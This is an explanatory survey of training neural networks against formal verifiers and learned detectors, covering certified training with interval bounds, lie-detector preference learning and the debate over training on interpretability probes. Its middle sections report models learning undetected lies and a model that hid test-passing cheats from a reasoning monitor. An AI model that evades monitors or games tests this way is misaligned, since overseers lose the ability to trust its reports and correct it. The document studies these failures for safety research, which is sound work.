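# Training models under pressure from formal checkers and verifiers

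## What formal checks of neural networks are and how they enter training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples. Nobody specifies how the finished network should reach its answers, so anyone who needs assurance about it has to look for that assurance after training. One source is a formal check, a test whose outcome has a stated mathematical meaning. Some formal checks prove that a network behaves in a given way on every input in some set. Others alter the network's internal computation and compare the effect with what we would expect from an explanation of the network.

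*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces today's proofs about neural networks back to Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a small factorial program was correct. Turing could compare his program with the mathematical definition of a factorial, but nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, so researchers prove only selected properties of neural networks. In 2018 they began running these proof procedures during training, which moves the weights towards values for which the proof succeeds. When a check steers training in this way, a network may learn to pass it in ways that its designers never intended.

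### A specification and its verifier

Consider a network that reads handwritten digits. Its input x is a grey image of 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1. Write f(x, θ) for the output, where θ stands for all the weights together. The output is a list of ten scores, one for each digit, and the highest score gives the prediction. If x shows a 7, a slight change in brightness ought not to turn it into a 1. To make that exact, fix a distance ε, say 0.1, and take every image x′ in which no pixel differs from its counterpart in x by more than ε. Let the margin m(x′, θ) be the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other nine. The requirement is then:

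m(x′, θ) > 0 for every x′ within distance ε of x.

This is a specification, an exact statement of which inputs it covers, which property should hold for them, and which function represents the network. The property is called local robustness. A single image x′ within the distance would be a counterexample if its margin were zero or less.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification, such as correctly classifying every image within a permitted distance of a given image. Testing images one at a time cannot prove this, since there are infinitely many of them, and a failed search for counterexamples cannot prove it either, since the search may miss some. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks that misclassify planted images within the permitted distance yet withstand the attack programs that normally find such images.

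A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it can prove every true claim given enough time. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a slightly stronger definition, in which a complete verifier produces either a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. A successful run yields a certificate, which is the proven result for one network and one specification. A certificate for this image of a 7 does not apply to other images, and it is no longer valid once the network's weights change.

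Complete verification can take a lot of computation. Finding the smallest margin exactly is an NP-complete problem (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*), and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Many verifiers therefore compute a provable lower bound on the smallest margin, b(x, θ), which takes less computation. If b is positive, the certificate follows. If b is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be fragile or the bound may be too loose. Such a verifier is sound but incomplete. Splitting the set of inputs into ever smaller pieces and bounding each piece can make it complete, but this takes more computation.

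A verification method can be sound in theory while the program that implements it has bugs. At a 2023 verification competition, the Marabou team reported that their verifier had succeeded on every instance of one benchmark, but the result was later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark of 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, which exposed faults in Marabou and two other leading verifiers. A proof about a theoretical network also does not rule out different behavior on real hardware. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) illustrates this with a network that flips its classes in a hostile deployment environment.

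### Causal checks and learned detectors

Specifications of this kind concern a network's inputs and outputs, not how it arrives at its answer. A causal check examines the network's internal computation. It requires an explanation in the form of a small causal model (a few named variables and the rules that connect them) and an alignment that maps parts of the network to those variables.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed explanation has two intermediate variables, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and a final step that compares them. In a hand-built network for this task, four neurons correspond to each variable. On the input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the answer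 is False. An interchange intervention runs the network on this input again, but gives the four neurons for the first variable the values they take on a different input, such as (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), where the first pair doesn't match. If the explanation is right, the network should now compute as though neither pair matched, and the answer should change to True. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions on which the network and the explanation give the same answer.

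The toy task has only 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to swap either variable alone, and a computer can try them all. For larger networks, researchers test a sample, so the accuracy is an average over the distribution they sampled from.

The neurons that an explanation maps to one of its variables are aligned components. All others are non-aligned, and Geiger and colleagues call them "forgotten" variables. A forgotten neuron can still contribute to the output. Another of their examples computes the larger of two positive numbers with three neurons, which hold x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ (each set to zero if negative) and x₁ + x₂. Half the sum of these three values is the maximum. For the numbers 3 and 5, the neurons hold 0, 2 and 8, which gives 5. The alignment drops the third neuron, which holds the 8, and the resulting causal model is still exact.

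A learned detector is a classifier trained to recognise unwanted behaviour from a network's activations (the values of its internal neurons) or from its text. A simple building block is the linear probe, which *Training Under Challenge* (Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) describes as an independent decoder trained on frozen intermediate representations. Probes can memorise their training examples, so researchers run control tasks to check for this. Unlike a formal verifier, even a good detector cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Its score is evidence about activations like the ones it was trained on.

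| Instrument | What it ranges over | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-based check | Every input in a stated set | The property holds on the whole set, provided the verifier is sound |
| Causal check | Sampled interventions on aligned components | Network and explanation agree at the measured rate on those interventions |
| Learned detector | Sampled activations or text | The detector's score is low on this sample |

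### Training under a check

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the task loss L(θ) small, where the loss measures how bad the network's predictions are on the training examples. Training under a check adds a second term:

minimise L(θ) + λ · C(θ).

The penalty C(θ) is zero when the network passes the check and larger the further the network is from passing. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. For the digit reader, C(θ) could be the average of max(0, t − b(x, θ)) over the training images, where t is a small positive number. This average is zero exactly when the verifier's bound is at least t on every training image. For a causal check, C(θ) would measure disagreement with the explanation over the sampled interventions, and for a learned detector it would be the average score.

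A check can be used in this formula only if it is possible to compute which small changes to the weights would improve its result. Albarghouthi explains that the simplest bounding methods are differentiable almost everywhere, so gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, can use them directly. A more precise method that calls an external linear-programming solver does not provide such a gradient.

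Certified training, the best-developed case, minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss over a set of inputs. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes an early recipe that multiplies the ordinary loss by κ and the provable bound by 1 − κ, then lowers κ from 1 to 0 during the ramp-up phase of training. Dividing by κ gives the formula above with λ = (1 − κ)/κ, so the pressure λ starts at 0 and grows without limit.

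The weights that pass the check form the set {θ : C(θ) = 0}. If the check is sound, every network with weights in that set has the stated property. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) contains a theorem of this form for networks used as witnesses that a randomly disturbed control system is safe. Once the bound-based training loss reaches zero, the witness is valid.

Adding a penalty does not guarantee that training will satisfy the constraint, as *Constrained domain adaptation for Image segmentation* (2019) acknowledges of its own method. *Position* (2025), which argues for hard constraints instead, gives a one-variable example in which no fixed penalty coefficient finds the best point that satisfies the constraint. Each coefficient either breaks the constraint or over-satisfies it, which makes the objective substantially worse. Researchers therefore check again after training. In certified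 training, they report both clean accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy, the share for which a complete verifier can prove robustness. A network usually passes on some inputs and fails on others.

A network can have a property and still fail the check for it. Albarghouthi remarks that one can always rewrite a network so that a loose verifier fails on it. An incomplete check therefore rejects some networks that have the property, and training under it favours networks that are easy to verify as well as networks that have the property.

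### Soundness and coverage

A check's soundness is easy to confuse with its coverage. A check is sound if every network in the passing set has the stated property, which is a question mathematics can settle. Its coverage is how much of a network's behaviour and internal computation it constrains. A soundness theorem has the form "if C(θ) = 0, then the property holds". It gives no information about anything the property leaves out, or about which member of the passing set training will reach.

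Suppose two digit classifiers are both certified at ε = 0.1 on every image in a collection, but one of them also outputs 1 whenever a bright white square appears in a corner that is normally black. Their certificates can be identical, because adding the square changes some pixels by far more than 0.1 and so puts the image outside the certified region. That region is tiny by volume. With 784 pixels, the images within 0.1 of a given one fill at most 0.2 to the power 784, or about 10 to the power −548, of the space of possible images. Volume exaggerates the problem, since nearly all of that space is meaningless noise, but the images left uncovered also include meaningful ones, such as those with the white square.

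Causal checks do not cover the non-aligned components or the interventions that nobody sampled. Yeganegi and colleagues make a similar point about a related problem, checking whether training has found the best achievable loss. They argue that passing a finite set of challenges supports a conclusion only about that set, and that any broader conclusion needs a separate argument for coverage.

Goodharting occurs when optimisation improves a measure without improving what it was meant to track. In the formula above, C(θ) falls while the thing its designers cared about stays the same. This happens most crudely with an unsound check, because the penalty can reach zero while the stated property is false. A sound check prevents that, but gaps in coverage can still leave the property true and its purpose unserved. For example, a network that answers 7 to every image provably meets the specification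 for every image of a 7, and only the task loss penalises it.

Relocation is a more specific failure, in which a network passes the check but the unwanted computation continues somewhere the check does not cover, such as on inputs outside the stated set or in non-aligned components. The network that answers 7 to everything is useless, but it is not an example of relocation. In the white-square case, relocation would mean that training under the check moved a flaw from inside the permitted distance to outside it. A better verifier would not help, because the verifier made no mistake. The specification would have to be wider, and Albarghouthi is among those who think writing specifications is harder than verifying them.

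### What the pressure acts on

The formula puts pressure on a model's weights. Researchers also apply formal checks to an explanation of a model or to its outputs, with different consequences.

When the explanation is under pressure, the weights stay frozen and the search runs over explanations or alignments until one scores well. Geiger and colleagues discuss one such method, which learns a rotation of a network's hidden values so that a given algorithm fits them. The network therefore cannot relocate anything, but the search can find an explanation that scores well on the test and describes the network poorly.

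When the outputs are under pressure, a program checks the model's outputs, such as mathematical proofs or code, and training rewards the model for those that pass. Training changes the weights, but the check never examines them. Soundness here means that an accepted proof establishes its theorem. Coverage concerns whether the theorem was the one the user wanted and what kind of computation produced the proof.

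There are two opposing hypotheses about what happens when training pushes a network's weights towards passing a check. According to the relocation hypothesis, so many different networks pass that training will usually find a nearby one that keeps the unwanted computation somewhere the check does not constrain. According to the transparency hypothesis, training to pass should favour simpler networks that people can also understand more easily, because a verifier with a limited budget, or an explanation with few variables, can succeed only on a network regular enough for crude reasoning to describe. Both could be true of different checks, or of the same check at different values of λ. Distinguishing between them requires measurements that were not used in training, namely searches for the unwanted behaviour on inputs and components outside the check, and interpretability tools whose results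 the penalty did not reward.

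## Evidence from training against learned detectors

Researchers can test the relocation hypothesis directly by training a language model against a learned detector and then counting how often the unwanted behaviour persists. Wehner and Fritz (2025) note in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* that training can shape a model's activations so that detectors miss behaviour that persists. Several experiments have varied the conditions that affect whether this happens.

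### Lie detectors in preference learning

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a setting in which a model can benefit from evading the detector. Their dataset holds about 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a user's question and two replies, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything has gone wrong with its recommendations. The background facts include a log of the app showing unsuitable content to children. The assistant admits this in the truthful reply and denies it in the deceptive one.

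The detector is a linear classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model. Cundy and Gleave fitted it on 5% of the examples, whose correct labels stand for careful and expensive human review. Simulated labellers then compared the two replies in each remaining example. They gave a reward of 2 to a lie the detector missed, −1 to a lie it caught, and 1 to a truthful reply. The rewards set the odds of each choice, so the labellers preferred an undetected lie to a truthful reply about 73% of the time.

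The detector's recall is the share of lies it flags. Cundy and Gleave varied recall by moving the detector's threshold, and compared two training methods. In GRPO, an on-policy method, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and training reinforces those that a separate reward model scores highly. DPO is off-policy and learns only from the fixed pairs in the dataset. The table gives the results of three runs on the same 100 prompts.

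| Training method | Detector recall | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly, to more than 85% of replies once the detector's recall fell below roughly 70 to 75%. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic levels of recall.

GRPO training must have found the kinds of lies that the detector missed, because the rewards alone do not explain its result. At recall r, a model that lied without regard to the detector would receive an average reward of 2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r, which exceeds the truthful reward of 1 only when r is below one third. GRPO produced lying models at twice that recall. Cundy and Gleave confirm that these models evaded the training detector with very high probability. They attribute the gap between GRPO and DPO to exploration, since GRPO gives feedback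 on many attempts at the same question and DPO on a single pair.

How close the model stayed to the original also affected how often it deceived. GRPO subtracts a penalty β · KL from the reward, where KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. When the detector's recall was near 70%, about 90% of replies were undetected lies at β below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β grew. When recall was near 91%, β made much less difference. The reference model descended from a chat model that its developers had already trained to be honest. Staying close to a dishonest reference model would presumably not help.

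High recall did not remove the incentive to deceive, because an undetected lie still earned the most. Cundy and Gleave suspect that their reward model failed to learn from the few undetected lies in its data. When they used a stronger reward model trained on the true rewards, deception generally increased at a given recall. They expect larger models to learn from fewer such examples, which could make a detector with 90% recall less protective than it was in this study. However, detectors also become more accurate as models grow. The study used one dataset and simulated labellers, and found no clear trend with model size between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

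### Probes as penalties and as rewards

In that experiment the detector influenced only the labels. Wehner and Fritz tested a more direct method, passing gradients through the detector. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model, on toxic online comments and added λ times a frozen probe's toxicity score to the loss, as in the penalty formula from the previous section. On 100 test prompts, 38% of replies were toxic without the penalty and 35% with it. The probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one, fell from 0.974 to 0.942, where 0.5 is guessing. The model had therefore partly evaded that probe, but a new probe fitted after training reached 0.973, so toxicity was still easy to detect from the activations.

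In another experiment, Wehner and Fritz used a probe only to choose the preferred and rejected replies for DPO. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and newly fitted probes detected toxicity with an AUC of 0.926. When a text classifier chose the pairs instead, toxic replies fell to 11%, but the AUC of new probes was only 0.770. Toxicity was therefore easier for new probes to detect after training on a probe's judgements than after training on a text classifier's. They ran a single seed and call their results noisy. They also cannot tell whether DPO removed the toxic reasoning or only the toxic output.

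In a larger experiment, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes as rewards to train the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its own false claims. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed corrections written by the model being trained. The full system produced 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model on its own, while 35 came from inserting corrections into the text during generation and 13 from corrections that fixed or withdrew a claim.

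Prasad and colleagues then ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations and found, in a test with one seed, that they ranked corrections about as well as before. The model still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so it had not escaped by saying less. These results are encouraging, but the evaluation reused the AI grader and tools that had supplied the probes' training labels, so errors shared by the labels and the evaluation could go unnoticed. Prasad and colleagues consider it plausible that further optimisation would lead to evasion.

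The outcomes may differ because of what else the training rewarded. Cundy and Gleave's labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth, whereas Prasad and colleagues gave no reward for false claims. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites a related finding by Kaufmann and colleagues about chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. They found that monitoring becomes less reliable when the reward on the reasoning conflicts with the reward on the output. The toxicity and hallucination studies also differ from the lie-detector study in model, task and method, so the comparison is only suggestive.

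The information available to a monitor also matters. The same essay describes an OpenAI experiment in which training penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed that it was cheating on coding tasks, for example by making tests pass without writing the required program. The model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed it. Josh Levy pointed out that the monitor had access to the model's reasoning but not its actions. If the monitor had also had access to the actions, solving the task honestly might have been easier than cheating.

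### The dispute over interpretability in training

Researchers disagree about whether developers should use such detectors in training at all. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the hallucination experiment, is a prominent advocate of doing so. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* concedes that naive training through a probe teaches a model to fool the probe. The essay recommends methods that do not oppose what the training data teach, such as rewards from a probe on a frozen copy of the model. It also suggests that developers use interpretability tools during training that need little compute, and keep slower, more thorough ones for a final test. The company acknowledges that this split is still hypothetical and that tools which share an assumption about how networks represent concepts may share blind spots.

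Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour. Developers already reward outputs that look good to a human or an AI judge, and he sees no fundamental reason to treat internal activations differently. Internals might even make some requirements easier to specify, such as that a model should not behave well only because it has recognised a test.

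Nanda worries less about training against a frozen probe than against one refitted every 100 steps. Developers can probably fit a new probe after training against a frozen one, and Wehner and Fritz's results support this on a small scale. Refitting the probe during training would probably change behaviour more effectively, but it would also push the model towards activations that no probe can read. Nanda is also less concerned when the probe supplies a reward without a gradient. A commenter on his essay expects the reverse, because reinforcement learning might teach evasion that works against many probes, while a gradient through one probe may defeat only that probe. Nanda replies that nobody knows yet and researchers should find out.

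Critics argue that training on a detector destroys its value as a test. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique" for the same reason. Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, argues that internals might deserve special treatment because developers who train against bad outputs can still examine the reasoning and, if that fails, the activations. Once they train against the activations too, a clean result may mean only that the activations have become misleading. Schoen also expects companies to assume that a useful method is harmless until someone proves otherwise.

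Nanda replies that interpretability is a collection of techniques, some of which may survive when others fail. He adds that it is still unproven as a test, since he does not trust any existing lie detector. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the tools developers hold out of training would fail in the same cases as the ones they train on. The experiments above offer little evidence on this. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes were of the same type as the ones used in training and looked for toxicity, which is easy to detect from text anyway.

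### Selecting models and training them

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott proposes a way to use detectors that avoids much of this problem. Developers would train each model without the detector, then run the detector once at the end. If the model failed, they would discard it and try a different training approach. A misaligned model here is one that pursues something other than what its developers intended, a meaning unrelated to the aligned components of a causal check.

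Suppose that half of 1,000 finished candidates are misaligned, and that the detector catches 90% of those and raises no false alarms. It removes 450 misaligned models and leaves 50. All 500 aligned models pass, so 50 of the 550 that pass are misaligned, or about 9%. In general, if q is the misaligned share of candidates and m is the detector's miss rate, the misaligned share of those that pass is

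q · m / (q · m + 1 − q).

MacDermott's own example is less favourable. It assumes that 90% of candidates are misaligned and that the test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Half of the models that pass are aligned, compared with one in ten before the test. Only 18% of candidates pass, so developers would need between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes.

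The calculation assumes that the miss rate m is fixed, but m changes under gradient pressure. The miss rate is the share of misaligned models from a particular training process that pass the detector, so it depends on that process as well as on the detector. Selection leaves the process unchanged, whereas a penalty alters it at every step by moving the weights in whatever direction lowers the detector's score. The score can fall because the unwanted behaviour weakens or because the detector no longer registers it. If the task reward favours the behaviour, making it undetectable loses less of that reward than weakening it, and the models that remain misaligned will increasingly be ones that pass.

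If m reaches 1, the formula gives q again. In the first example, every model then passes, and half of them are misaligned. Cundy and Gleave's results show a similar shift for individual replies. At 57% recall, the detector missed 43% of the lies in the original dataset, but after GRPO training it missed almost all of the model's lies.

MacDermott compares this to offering a million pounds to a French speaker and testing candidates by asking them to translate a phrase. A stranger who can translate it on the spot probably speaks French, but someone who has read about the offer on a poster can look up the phrase first.

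*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects that training can change q as well as m. A penalty early in training might steer some models towards good behaviour before bad behaviour takes hold. The figures below are illustrative and still assume no false alarms.

| Use of the detector | Misaligned candidates | Miss rate | Misaligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
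| Selection only | 50% | 10% | 9% |
| Training, no change in behaviour | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Training, some improvement | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Training, large improvement | 5% | 100% | 5% |

Training against the detector is the better choice here only if it brings the misaligned share below about 9%. That could happen, so MacDermott's claim that such training is "doomed" is too strong as a general rule. But every model passes the detector in the last three rows, so developers would need another instrument to find out which of those rows they are in.

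Selection also has limits. MacDermott accepts that it helps only when some approaches produce aligned models and others don't. If none do, every model that passes is misaligned, however good the detector. If 1% of candidates are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass the test, only about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. Developers also tend to use earlier scores when deciding what to try next, which brings back some of the pressure. MacDermott expects this pressure to be much weaker than the pressure from gradients, as it usually is when researchers choose among ordinary models by their scores on held-out data.

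### What carries over to formal checks

Some of the errors in these experiments come from the boundary that a detector learns between good and bad examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an extreme case. Probes fitted only on contexts where a model complied with its instructions had an AUC near zero at the model's last layer, so they almost always ranked false answers above true ones. Probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts had an AUC of 1.000 at the same layer. The activations contained the information, but the first probes learned the wrong boundary because their training data was too narrow.

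A sound verifier has no such boundary to exploit. For the property in its specification, m is zero whatever weights training reaches. This matters because certified training sends gradients directly through the check, and Goodfire concedes that doing this fails when the check is a naive probe.

Like learned detectors, formal checkers can have incomplete coverage. For unwanted behaviour outside the specification, m can be close to 1 before training begins, and then selection offers no protection either. Training under the check can raise m further if moving a flaw outside the specified inputs reduces task performance less than removing it would. The detector experiments cannot show how often this would happen, because they do not distinguish lies that fell on the wrong side of a learned boundary from lies unlike anything in the detector's training data.

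## Training a network to satisfy a provable bound

Certified training uses a sound verifier, so it cannot fail in the way that training against a probe does. It still changes the network in other ways, because the bounds used in training are crude and so favour networks that are easy to analyse. Most of the evidence on how this works comes from small image classifiers and one bounding method, interval bound propagation (IBP).

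### Interval bound propagation step by step

IBP replaces each number in the network's computation with an interval that is certain to contain it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues made it a practical training method in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). The steps below apply their version to the digit reader from the first section and its image x of a 7.

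The computation starts with an input box. Each pixel xᵢ becomes the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, so the box contains every permitted image.

The box then passes through an affine layer, which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants c. It is convenient here to describe an interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. The layer changes them as follows:

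new μ = Wμ + c

new r = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. Take a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no constant, whose inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3]. The centres are 0.5 and 0.2 and both radii are 0.1. The new centre is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, the new radius is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the neuron's interval is [0.5, 1.1].

Most affine layers feed into a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A larger input never produces a smaller output, so IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval. For example, [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3].

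Repeating these steps through the whole network gives an interval for each of the ten scores. In the worst case the intervals allow, the score for 7 is at the lower end of its interval and every other score is at its upper end. Subtracting the highest of the other upper ends from the lower end for 7 therefore gives b(x, θ), the provable lower bound on the margin from the first section.

Gowal and colleagues tighten this bound slightly by subtracting the last layer's score formulas before computing an interval. Suppose a hidden value h lies between 0 and 1, the score for 7 is 3h, and the score for 1 is 2h. Separate intervals for the two scores, [0, 3] and [0, 2], allow a margin as low as −2. Subtracting first gives a margin of h, which is at least 0.

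The training loss combines the ordinary scores with the worst-case ones:

κ · ℓ(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case scores)

Here ℓ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which is low when the correct class scores well above the others. No image in the box can produce a higher loss than the worst-case scores do, so the second term is a provable upper bound.

Two of these quantities, κ and ε, change gradually during training. κ starts at 1, so that the network learns the task first, and falls only to 1/2. The pressure λ therefore stops at 1, whereas in the recipe from the first section it grew without limit. The distance ε starts at 0, where the box contains only x and the two loss terms are equal, and rises to its target. Gowal and colleagues found that this gradual increase in ε was necessary. They also found that training at a larger ε than the one used for testing can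 help. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their best network at a test distance of ε = 0.1 was trained at ε = 0.2.

IBP needs about as much computation as two extra passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, one epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, and two minutes with an earlier certified method by Wong and colleagues.

### Cancellation and loose bounds

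Intervals don't capture how two quantities vary together. Suppose x ranges over [−1, 1], two hidden units h₁ and h₂ both equal x, and the output is h₁ − h₂, which is always 0. IBP gives each unit the interval [−1, 1] and subtracts the intervals as though the units could vary independently, so its interval for the output is [−2, 2]. If both outgoing weights are zero instead, the network computes the same function, but the interval is [0, 0].

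One of these networks can be changed continuously into the other. If the outgoing weights are a and −a, the output is 0 for every a, and the interval is [−2a, 2a] for positive a. The task loss does not depend on a, but the loss on the worst-case scores falls as a shrinks, so gradient descent pushes a towards zero. This removes the two cancelling paths, even though they never affected the output.

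This pair of units did nothing useful, but a network can also use cancellation to compute its answer. If h₁ = x + y and h₂ = x, the output h₁ − h₂ equals y. With x and y both in [−1, 1], IBP gives an interval of [−3, 3], three times as wide as the true range. To satisfy the bound, the network has to compute y without adding x and then subtracting it.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem exactly for networks with only affine layers. With two weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the smallest correct output box has radius |W₂W₁|ε, whereas IBP gives |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP takes absolute values before summing the paths from input to output, so opposite contributions can't cancel as they do in the smallest box. In the opening example the radii are |1 − 1| = 0 for the smallest box and 1 + 1 = 2 for IBP. The paper defines tightness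 as the smallest box's radius divided by IBP's, so a tightness of 1 means IBP is exact.

IBP is exact on such a network only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. If no weights are zero, this leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² input-output signs free in a network with d inputs and d outputs, or 19 out of 100 when d is 10. For example, if raising one input raises two outputs, a second input that raises one of those outputs must also raise the other. Zero weights loosen the restriction by removing paths that could conflict, which gives some reason to expect IBP training to produce sparse networks.

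The bounding method determines which cancellations training penalizes. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with an input z between 0 and 1 and two hidden units, 2 + z and 2 − z. Their sum is always 4, but plain interval arithmetic gives [3, 5]. Because both units are always positive, the ReLUs have no effect, and the paper's improved method can add the two formulas before computing an interval. This gives exactly 4, so training with that method does not penalize the pair.

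### How networks adapt to the bound

In 2018 it was reasonable to doubt that IBP could train useful networks, because its bounds are loose for ordinary ones. Several groups had concluded that certified training needed tighter bounds that take more computation. Mao and colleagues later calculated that at the start of training, the expected tightness of IBP bounds is about 0.056 for two random layers joined by 500 hidden units, and that it falls exponentially as the network gets deeper.

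Gowal and colleagues showed that training can instead adapt the network to the loose bound. In a demonstration on 13 points in a plane, IBP's box around the possible outputs was far too large at first but shrank closely around them during training. For larger networks, they compared the verified error from IBP alone with that from an exact solver. Verified error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong or for which the proof fails. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and an ε of 8/255 allows each colour value to change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

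| Dataset and ε | Verified error, IBP alone | Verified error, exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

At the larger distances, the crude method's results were within half a percentage point of the exact method's. The networks also lowered the best verified error at the time from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

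Mao and colleagues confirmed the effect by measuring tightness directly. They trained small CIFAR-10 networks at many values of ε, and with IBP the tightness rose with ε until it reached 0.98. Adversarial training, in which an attack program searches within the permitted distance for an image that fools the network and the network trains on what it finds, barely changed the tightness. The adaptation therefore comes from training on the bound, since a network can learn to resist attacks without this adaptation.

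### The paradox of certified training

Training with a tighter bound often produces a worse network. This is surprising if training adapts a network to whichever bound it uses, because a tighter bound rules out fewer networks and so should allow better ones. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with five bounding methods and certified it at ε = 0.3. They measured each method's tightness on a separate, ordinarily trained network, by how many images the method could certify as ε grew. Higher numbers mean tighter bounds, and the measure differs from the one Mao and colleagues used. The last two columns show the properties they propose as an explanation.

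| Bounding method | Tightness | Certified after training | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

hBox is provably tighter than IBP, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. Jovanović and colleagues prove that a perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with hBox. Since real training does worse, the fault must lie in the search for weights.

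A bound is continuous if a tiny change in the weights never makes it jump. hBox's bound is not continuous, as a variant of the example above shows. Let two hidden units both equal ReLU(x + w), where x is in [−1, 1] and w is an adjustable parameter. The output is one unit minus the other, so it is always 0. When w is between −1 and 1, the input to each ReLU may be negative or positive, so hBox uses the plain interval [0, 1 + w] for each unit, and its lower bound on the output is −(1 + w). Once w reaches 1, the inputs are never negative and the ReLUs have no effect. hBox then subtracts the two identical formulas, and the bound jumps from nearly −2 to the correct value of 0.

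Just below w = 1, reducing w raises the bound a little, so the gradient moves training away from the far better value on the other side of the jump. IBP's bound stays at −2 for every w above 1, so it misses the correct value there, but it has no jumps. CROWN's bound jumps because CROWN switches between two ways of bounding a ReLU, depending on which end of the interval is further from zero.

Sensitivity concerns how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If all the first-layer weights move by an amount δ in the direction of the gradient, IBP's bound is piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN bound an uncertain ReLU with a sloping line of slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the ends of its input interval. This makes the bound a ratio of polynomials in δ, whose degree multiplies at each layer. For three weight layers of 100 units each, Jovanović and colleagues' formula gives a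 degree of up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima, where gradient descent gets stuck. Jovanović and colleagues also observed both the jumps and the erratic curves in plots from real MNIST networks.

IBP gave the highest certified accuracy in five of the six tested combinations of dataset and network. Each change made to the other methods to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity tended to damage another property, and none of the new versions beat IBP.

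The explanation fits these results, but Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that it does not settle how much each property contributes. Tightness still matters. When they loosened IBP moderately, it certified 73.4% of MNIST images, while a tighter variant with a few jumps certified 78.3%. Training collapsed when there were a great many jumps.

The paradox also applies mainly to training with a single method. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reran the leading certified training methods with equal tuning. CROWN-IBP, which combines IBP with a tighter method, certified 57.1% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 56.0% for IBP. At 8/255 it did worse than IBP, certifying 32.6% compared with 35.3%.

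### Tightness and lost accuracy

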